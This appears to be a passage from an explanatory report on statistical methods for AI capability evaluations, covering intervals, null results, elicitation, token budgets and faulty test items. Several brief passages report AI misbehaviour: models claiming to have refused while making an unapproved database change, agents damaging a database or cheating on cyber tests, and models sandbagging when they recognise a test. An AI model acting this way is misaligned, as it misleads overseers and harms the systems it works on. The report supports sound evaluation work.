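The mixed model gave about the same scores as simple averaging and narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also separates the variance between reruns of the same question from the variance between questions. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments, a group of the AI models averaged roughly 83%. Their results on the table task were more consistent across reruns of the same question but varied more between questions. Reruns would therefore add more precision to the score on arguments, and new questions would add more to the score on tables. The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions.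 On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so it would be risky to assume that questions that are hard for human experts are also hard for AI models.

The mixed model gets its extra precision by making more assumptions. The simple version above assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question which is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. NIST claims good results only when the mixed model is "well specified", meaning that its assumptions roughly fit the data. An evaluator can test some of these assumptions, which is an advantage over methods that leave theirs unstated. But the choice of model is still a source of structural uncertainty that the narrower interval does not include.

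### Related items and paired comparisons

All of these calculations treat the items as independent. Miller's paper is the usual reference in AI evaluation for what to do when they are not, a method called clustered standard errors. If items come in families of $m$, and any two results in a family have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the score is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

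$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 600 chemistry questions mentioned earlier gave an interval from about 63% to 71%, assuming the questions were independent. If they came in 100 families of six, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the variance would be 3.5 times as large and the interval would run from about 60% to 74%.

Miller found corrections of this size in real data. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and the correction raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On another reading test it rose by only a tenth, so the evaluator has to do the calculation to know whether the correction matters.

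Comparisons between AI models allow a correction in the other direction. If two AI models attempt the same items, they tend to find the same ones hard, and some of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between their scores on individual items. Suppose that each AI model has a standard error of 4.1 points, from the design with 100 items and ten runs, and that one scores ten points higher than the other. Without the pairing, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the two might be equally good. With a correlation of 0.5 it runs from 2 to 18. A government that asks whether a new AI model is more dangerous than the last one should get the paired figure where possible, and the evaluator can calculate it only from results on each item,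 not from two published averages.

### HiBayES and the small-sample problem

Miller's formulas work well with many items, because averages of many independent results closely follow a bell curve. Tests of AI agents, meaning AI models that act through tools over many steps, often have few items. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. HiBayES is their framework for getting usable estimates from small samples, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

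The framework models an evaluation in levels: runs belong to items, items to subject areas, and subject areas to broader domains. It then uses partial pooling, which adjusts the estimate for each item using results from similar items. Suppose an AI model has succeeded in all five runs of one hacking challenge, while its success rates on similar challenges centre on 50%. The five runs alone give an estimate of 100%. If the evidence from the other challenges counts as four extra runs, two of them successes, the estimate becomes $7/9$, or 78%. After 50 successes in 50 runs, it would be $52/54$, or 96%, because the challenge's own data would count for much more relative to the other evidence.

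Partial pooling protects against reading too much into a lucky streak. But an AI model may really be much better at one dangerous task than at related ones, and with only a few runs, pooling would pull that task's result towards the average. A report that uses partial pooling should therefore give the raw counts as well.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so its ranges are credible intervals. Given a starting assumption about which values are plausible (the prior), a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Most people misread confidence intervals this way. Luettgau and colleagues ask why, with a capability threshold at 25% correct, a score of 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky, and they propose reporting probabilities instead. If an AI model gets 28 of 100 independent items right, and the analyst starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, the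 probability that the true rate is above 25% is a little over three in four. An official can weigh that probability against the downsides of acting, whereas "28%, above the threshold" makes the question seem settled.

In 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of making intervals, on question sets and on an agent test:

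- The "naive" confidence interval ignores the levels altogether.
- An item-level bootstrap draws items at random from the results, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score many times and takes the middle 95% of the answers.
- A cluster bootstrap does the same with whole groups of related results.
- A hierarchical Bayesian analysis is the HiBayES approach.

The methods that ignored the levels gave biased estimates and could show false differences between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the levels, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian analysis was the steadiest on the agent test. Its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

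This comparison distributes its analyses in the HiBayES software, so it is hardly a neutral test of HiBayES. Other work supports the objection to the simplest methods, however. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found that resampling only the runs "dramatically" understates the uncertainty in tests of agents that operate computers. It recommends resampling the scenarios first and then the runs within each. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. Miller's formulas are probably enough for an evaluation with hundreds of unrelated items, but the choice of method can change the conclusion when there are only a dozen tasks with five runs of each.

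### Ten runs of "The Last Ones"

The smallest sample is a single item, "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that UK AISI built. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has about 20 computers in four sections. The AI model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

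In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. The version matters because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that part of a public argument about how good Mythos Preview was came from people citing tests of different versions.

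The formula behind the earlier intervals is unreliable for ten runs. It would give 2% to 58% for three successes, and an interval of zero width after ten failures. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated from the probability of each possible number of successes. For three successes in ten, its lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. This gives about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. "Exact" refers to the arithmetic, and the interval tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 11% to 60% for three successes.

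Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly. Together they had nine successes in 20 runs. If the version made no difference, chance would split those nine at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time ($p \approx 0.37$). The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

That does not show that the two versions are equal. If their true success rates were exactly 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 50 runs of each version, and UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes) for every run. A Bayesian analysis of the same 20 runs, with all success rates equally likely at the start, puts the probability that the later version is better at about 90%. This is compatible with the 0.37, which is the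 chance of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed. An analyst who expected the two versions to perform similarly would start from a different prior and get a probability below 90%. But the later version also finished 3 of 10 runs of a second range that no AI model had solved before, which is separate evidence of improvement.

An official could accurately tell a minister something like this: "Both versions can carry out the whole simulated attack without human help. The newer one succeeded in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the older one. It is probably better, but there were too few runs to say by how much." The first sentence does not depend on a confidence interval, because one success by each version establishes it.

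The official should not say that the AI model's success rate has doubled or that the model has a 60% chance of breaking into a company, and should not report "no significant difference" as "no change". A single run can also change the result. UK AISI first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder, but AISI's May post gives 3 of 10, which moves the exact confidence interval from 3–56% to 7–65%.

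A minister may care more about the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds than about the chance that a single attempt does. If each run is independent and succeeds 30% of the time, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. The same calculation gives 29% at the lower limit of the exact interval for 3 successes in 10 runs, and more than 99% at the upper limit. This suggests planning for an attacker who eventually succeeds, at least on networks where failed attempts go unnoticed.

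### What no interval covers

The ten runs are ten attempts at one item. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range as a single task, so $n = 1$ in the variance formula, and the data do not show how success varies between networks. The interval of 7% to 65% is for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, on a benchmark with one question. If networks differed as much as the items in the earlier example, with a between-item variance of 0.16, the standard error for a similar unseen network would be 41 points even after ten runs.

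Larger evaluations have a milder version of this problem. Miller describes the items as drawn from a hypothetical, unseen pool. In practice, evaluators write the items they can and prefer ones a computer can mark, so the pool may not resemble real attacks.

Adding more test items also does not make up for a narrow choice of set-ups. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated that even adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of AI model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benchmarks used so few scaffolds.

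Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what the capability is and how it shows up in a test. For "The Last Ones", the theory is that an AI model able to cross this network could cross a real one. AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems, because the range has no active defenders and the AI model faces no penalty for setting off security alerts.

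## What a null result can show

A null result is an evaluation in which the AI model never showed the capability. It gives an upper limit on how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test. This is a narrower finding than "the AI model can't do this", which is how officials may interpret it. Whether the limit is reassuring depends on how rare the harm would be and how well the test would have drawn out the capability if the model had it.

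### The upper bound after no successes

Suppose every run succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ runs fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, the evaluator looks for the value of $p$ at which $n$ straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

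Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

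If a model fails every run, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26% after ten runs and about 1% after 300. This bound is slightly lower than the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval, which is 31% for ten runs, because the bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

An upper bound on the success rate is less reassuring than it looks if attackers can keep trying. If the true rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For example, 300 runs without a success are still consistent with a 1% success rate, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To show that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of any success, an evaluator would need about 17,500 runs without a success.

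A single clean run shows very little. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave AI agents write access to a simulated company database and checked whether they damaged it. In 2,128 runs with nine AI models, no combination of model and task did damage every time. For the 13 combinations in the main development set that sometimes did, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. (The figure for a separate set was 57.5%, but that set had only five such combinations, too few to count as confirmation under Khurdi's own rules.) Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any damage. These experiments tested for accidents rather than dangerous capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies when an expert tries each scenario once.

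### Testing for absence

Governments often have in mind a success rate they could not tolerate, and want to know whether the test has excluded it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the true rate is at or above a threshold $p_0$, and rejects that assumption only if a true rate of $p_0$ would produce as few successes as were observed, or fewer, at most 5% of the time.

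This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, so an AI model is still presumed dangerous after a small test. To exclude a threshold success rate of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 runs with no successes, or 473 runs with at most one. No result from ten runs could exclude that rate, because a model right at the threshold would fail all ten about 90% of the time.

The test also needs power, meaning a good chance of clearing an AI model that is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, the 299-run test clears the model 74% of the time, and the 473-run test clears it 92% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, the 299-run test clears it only 22% of the time. Failing to clear a model is therefore weak evidence that it is above the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their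 policy claims, but they do not name the evaluations in their abstract.

A sequential test can save runs. After each run, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at a safe success rate by their probability at the threshold rate. With 0.1% as the safe rate and 1% as the threshold, every failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009 and every success divides it by ten. The evaluator could declare the capability absent once the ratio reaches 20, which takes 332 runs if the model never succeeds, and give up if early successes push the ratio too low. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

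Evaluators usually test many capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. Suppose an AI model is right at the 1% threshold for 20 different capabilities, and the evaluator tests each with 299 runs. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests, which raises the requirement to 597 clean runs each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, which is less strict but depends on how the tests are related. Colombi and colleagues give the equivalent correction for the upper bound. With $M$ categories and an error rate of $\alpha$, it is

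$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}$$

or about 2% for 20 categories with 300 runs each, instead of 1%. They warn against counting only the categories that produced no successes, since choosing those after seeing the data makes the bound too low.

The correction matters when a report clears each capability separately. An evaluator doesn't need it to claim that all 20 capabilities are absent, if they make that claim only when every test clears its capability. The claim would be false if any capability were at or above the threshold, but that capability's own test has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

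### Kaur's evidential ceiling

A hypothesis test gives a yes or a no, but an official may prefer to know how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses this with an "evidential ceiling", the most that any single result could shift the odds between two hypotheses when the number of tests is limited.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. Under the hypothesis of elevated risk, the AI model produces a harmful output for one prompt in 1,000. Under the hypothesis of acceptable risk the rate is half that. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the odds of elevated risk change by a factor of

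$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

Someone who started at 50% would now put the probability of elevated risk at about 44%. Kaur's other case, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, is more encouraging, because the same clean result multiplies the odds by about 0.07 and lowers the probability to 7%. Seeing no harmful outputs is informative at a rate of 1%, where the evaluator would expect about five, but at 0.1% there was a good chance of seeing none anyway.

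By the same logic, a single harmful output can raise or lower the odds of elevated risk, depending on the assumed rates. With the lower pair of rates, it raises the odds by a factor of 1.54, so it is stronger evidence than a clean result. With the higher pair, it lowers them to about 0.15 times their previous value, because one harmful output is closer to the number expected under the safer hypothesis. The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%.

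The number of clean trials an evaluator needs rises in proportion as the harm gets rarer. In Kaur's calculations, where the acceptable rate is always half the elevated one for the last two rows, it is:

| Goal | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of a clean result at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
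| Odds of elevated risk fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right goal depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe AI model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to meet the goal in the last row of the table. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, which is enough for that goal if the elevated rate is 1% but far too few if it is 0.1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that if any kind of weapons-related harm is that rare, governments should ask for another kind of evidence instead of a bigger test set. Kaur does not claim that any is, since those rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

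*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is a single-author preprint. Its arithmetic is correct, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. The factor also depends on which hypotheses the analyst chooses to compare, even when the test result is the same. Comparing a rate of 0.1% with zero, rather than with 0.05%, changes the factor from 0.77 to 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

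Null results have a larger limitation in dangerous-capability evaluations, which often test whether an AI model can do a task at all. Kaur treats that as a separate question from how often the model succeeds. If successes would be rare, a null result provides almost no evidence about whether the model can do the task.

### Failures that all the runs share

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent. If 300 prompts come from 12 families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts. The upper bound after no successes then rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur notes that this adjustment is only approximate, but clustering always raises the bound, because it makes zero successes more likely at a given success rate.

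Weak elicitation is a worse problem because it can make every run fail for the same reason. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that an AI model has some capability. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the evaluator's set-up can draw it out, in which case each run succeeds 30% of the time. Otherwise, no run succeeds. The probability that a capable AI model produces $n$ straight failures is then

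$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7^n$$

More runs shrink the second term but don't change the first. The official should put the probability that the AI model has the capability at 24% after ten runs that find nothing, and at 23% after a thousand. If a second set-up, also with a 70% chance of working, finds nothing either, the probability drops to about 8%, provided that the two set-ups would fail for unrelated reasons. The low test sensitivity that Bova and colleagues describe also leaves real capabilities undetected.

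The 70% is invented, and in most evaluations nobody knows the real figure. Kaur suggests estimating it with a positive control, a reference AI model known to have the capability. The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure would succeed against a model of acceptable risk. If a red-teaming campaign elicits harm from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.11. In Kaur's example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to lower the odds as much. If the campaign's rates are 90% and 85%, one failure multiplies the odds by only 0.67. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The estimated success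 rate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

Elicitation has made a large difference to test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance.

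Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse, where the evaluator only needs to get more out of the AI model than attackers could, not find its ultimate limit. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or if the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state. So a null result might reasonably support the claim that amateurs are unlikely to manage the task with today's tools, which is much weaker than the claim that the model can't do it.

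Scoring can also miss a success. Khurdi found that models in one family made a database change that required approval while claiming to have refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, and repeating the run would not have corrected the mistake.

Claims that *no* prompt will elicit a capability are even harder to support. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that a limited number of tests can establish an AI model's average performance on tasks drawn from a known distribution, but in general cannot establish that it behaves correctly on every task, because all the exceptions may be among the untested tasks. If ten of a million possible prompts unlock a capability, 1,000 prompts chosen at random will miss all ten about 99% of the time. The proof treats the model as a black box, so the evaluator cannot infer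 its behaviour on one prompt from its behaviour on another. Real AI models often respond similarly to similar requests, so the result doesn't show that hidden exceptions are common. But a claim about every prompt has to rest on some assumption about how the model's behaviour on different prompts is related, as well as on the tests.

When evaluators argue that an AI model is too weak to be dangerous, the AI Security Institute wants them to explain why their tests were sufficient, for example by showing that they followed best practice against sandbagging and poor elicitation. It considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as results approach a threshold. This seems right, because a model that fails even the easy steps would need much better elicitation to become dangerous, while one just below the threshold might need only a better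 scaffold.

### "Did not", "cannot rule out" and "threshold not crossed"

Officials often receive these results as a short phrase, such as "did not", rather than a number. "Did not" describes only the runs that took place. When UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to finish "The Last Ones", it implied that the earlier models it had tested did not. That remains true even if someone later gets one of those models to finish with a better scaffold. A reader who changes "did not" to "could not" adds a claim that the elicitation was good enough to show what the model can do. Even the record of runs is hard to weigh without knowing how many there were, and Kaur found exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials for only one measure across nine public reports.

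"Cannot rule out" commits the author to even less about the AI model. In August 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework. In hypothesis-testing terms, OpenAI had not rejected the presumption of danger. That is compatible with either a 2% or a 90% chance that Astra was at the Critical level, and an evaluator who had run no tests could truthfully have said the same. The phrase is more informative about who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI acted as if the danger might be real and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

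*Path to Astra* (2026) records that on 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first AI model at the Critical level. Unlike the August statement, this classification would be wrong if Astra turned out to be below that level. The change does not show that the August wording was a mistake, since "cannot rule out" is consistent with either outcome. An official would still want to know whether OpenAI had seen Astra demonstrate the ability or had only been unable to rule it out.

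"Threshold not crossed" is the most demanding of the three claims. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had found substantial ability and placed it below the threshold, so this was not a null result. The claim depends on where the threshold is and on whether the model's real ability, as opposed to its test performance, falls below it. If better elicitation took Mythos 5 over the threshold, "threshold not crossed" would be false, even though "did not" would still be true of the original tests.

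The phrase also does not indicate whether the author is 55% or 99% sure, or how close the AI model came. The AI Security Institute's advice implies that these details matter most when the model is near the threshold. According to the online critique *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, companies' results often look strong, and the companies usually do not explain why they think these results indicate safety.

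## Controlled experiments on test conditions and on human users

How close an AI model comes to a threshold depends partly on the test. Evaluators can measure some of this effect by keeping the AI model fixed and changing the test, for example by using a different scaffold or allowing more computing power. They can also give the AI model to a group of people and compare them with people who don't have it. Both kinds of experiment address uncertainties that repeating the same test would not reduce.

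### Elicitation as an experiment

UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, which makes it hard to compare one team's effort with another's. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, introduced a checklist to make the work more uniform. Researchers first choose a baseline, such as the AI model's performance with a simple prompt, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot study. Then they change the set-up. They might add a prompt that encourages planning, give the model a command line, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. The difference from the baseline is an estimate of what the change added.

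UK AISI's researchers also report the changes that did not help. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds ten times each, and every run has a 30% chance of success. There is about an 80% chance that at least one scaffold will succeed in five or more runs. An evaluator who reports only that scaffold will claim an improvement that came from luck. Running that scaffold again on new tasks would probably expose the mistake.

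UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A simple prompt might represent an amateur, and an elaborate scaffold with several cooperating agents might represent a well-funded group. Officials can then find out which kind of attacker a score represents, which is easier to establish than whether the elicitation was good enough in general.

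No single international standard covers this work. NAAIMES (2026), the international network that UK AISI coordinates, omits scaffold design from its best-practice document and refers evaluators to more specialised guides, including one from NIST.

### Success as a curve over the computing budget

An AI agent working on a long task keeps using tokens until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit set by the evaluator. These limits used to make little difference, because most models got stuck well before reaching them. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular had each rerun part of their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets, and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of UK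 AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI's illustration is an AI model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an average gain per doubling of

$$\frac{30-5}{\log_2(50/2)} \approx 5.4 \text{ points}$$

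If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would bring the success rate to about 35%. The pattern must end somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but the runs up to 50 million tokens don't show where.

A determined attacker could afford these budgets. With the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost UK AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, that would be about $33. UK AISI found that the cost per success falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

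UK AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the AI model's contribution from that of the scaffold, which included a tool that compressed the record of earlier work so that long runs could continue.

A follow-up, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, treats capability as a function of the token budget. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the leading AI models on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who heard only the first figure could reasonably conclude that the models could not complete day-long tasks.

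The token limit also affects some tasks more than others. In the cyber and software tasks that UK AISI analysed, agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that UK AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluator stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

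More computing does not improve scores on every task, though. On HealthBench, a medical test, every AI model's score levelled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive exercise in which agents investigate an attack from security records. Agents in that exercise often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key clue. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a low-budget score, and has to measure how scores change with budget for each kind of task.

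An evaluator can plot the whole curve of success rate against budget from one set of long runs by checking how much of the budget each run had used when it succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this method, which avoids confusing the effect of the budget with differences between runs. But an agent that knew it had a small budget might have worked differently from the start, and the method misses this.

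### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, is an unusually clear example of a scaffold effect, although it does not measure a dangerous capability. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same AI model on the same games.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the AI model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the AI model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The two headline scores differ in a second way as well, because ARC Prize obtained them at different settings for how much the AI model reasons. The full results are:

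| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the scaffold adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about three on the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had varied the effort only on the Provider Adapter would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Changing one condition at a time can therefore mislead an evaluator who never tests combinations.

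OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older AI model, which it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). There, too, the settings preserved reasoning and compressed long conversations.

Astra's two scores are both correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare AI models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well an AI model does with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter score is usually closer to what a government wants to know, because an attacker may have those features too. To claim that one AI model is more capable than another, evaluators need to test both with the same scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including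 TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Faulty test items

A score can also be wrong because the test contains errors. For example, a mistake in the answer key can turn a correct solution into a failure. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

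Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the error rate were much lower. After a second review of a random subsample, it reported that about one problem in 20 needed correction. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed a rate of 10% and called that conservative. The true rate became clearer only after Epoch AI changed how it checked the problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. An evaluator's estimate of its own error rate can therefore be far off even when expert mathematicians have checked the problems.

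A simple calculation shows what such errors can do to a score. Suppose an AI model can solve 80% of the problems, but the answer key for 30% of them rejects every correct answer. The AI model's score will be

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.56$$

With 300 problems, the usual 95% interval would run from about 50% to 62%, so it would exclude the true value by a wide margin. (The 30% is invented. An error rate of 42% does not mean that scores were 42% too low, since not every error has this effect.)

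Scores rose after Epoch AI corrected errors in FrontierMath, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Such errors may therefore matter little when comparing AI models but a lot when a decision depends on whether a score is above a threshold.

In a cyber test, the equivalent fault might be a target computer that never starts properly, so that every run fails and the result looks exactly like a lack of ability. Reading the transcripts of the runs can expose this. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and tool-use faults among the quality problems. Faults can also raise a score, if an agent reaches the flag without doing the intended work. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability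 evaluations, and METR, which estimates time horizons, has to decide whether to count such runs as successes.

### When an AI model recognises a test

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Clues might include invented company names, an unusually tidy network, or a question in the style of a published benchmark. This can lower or raise the score. A model might deliberately underperform, or refuse a request it would accept from an ordinary user. It might also do better than in real use, because it can infer that a solution exists and keep looking.

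Suppose an AI model recognises the test in half of its runs. It succeeds in 10% of those runs and 50% of the others. The evaluator will measure an average of 30%, and after 1,000 runs the interval will be less than three points either side. But if the model never mistakes real use for a test, its success rate there will be 50%, which is far outside the interval even though the interval is accurate for the test.

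An evaluator can check whether an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running matched versions of each task, with and without the most obvious clues that the task is a test. If the scores differ, those clues affect the result. If the scores do not differ, recognition may have no effect, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The model's written reasoning can help when it mentions a test, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

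### A range across conditions is not a confidence interval

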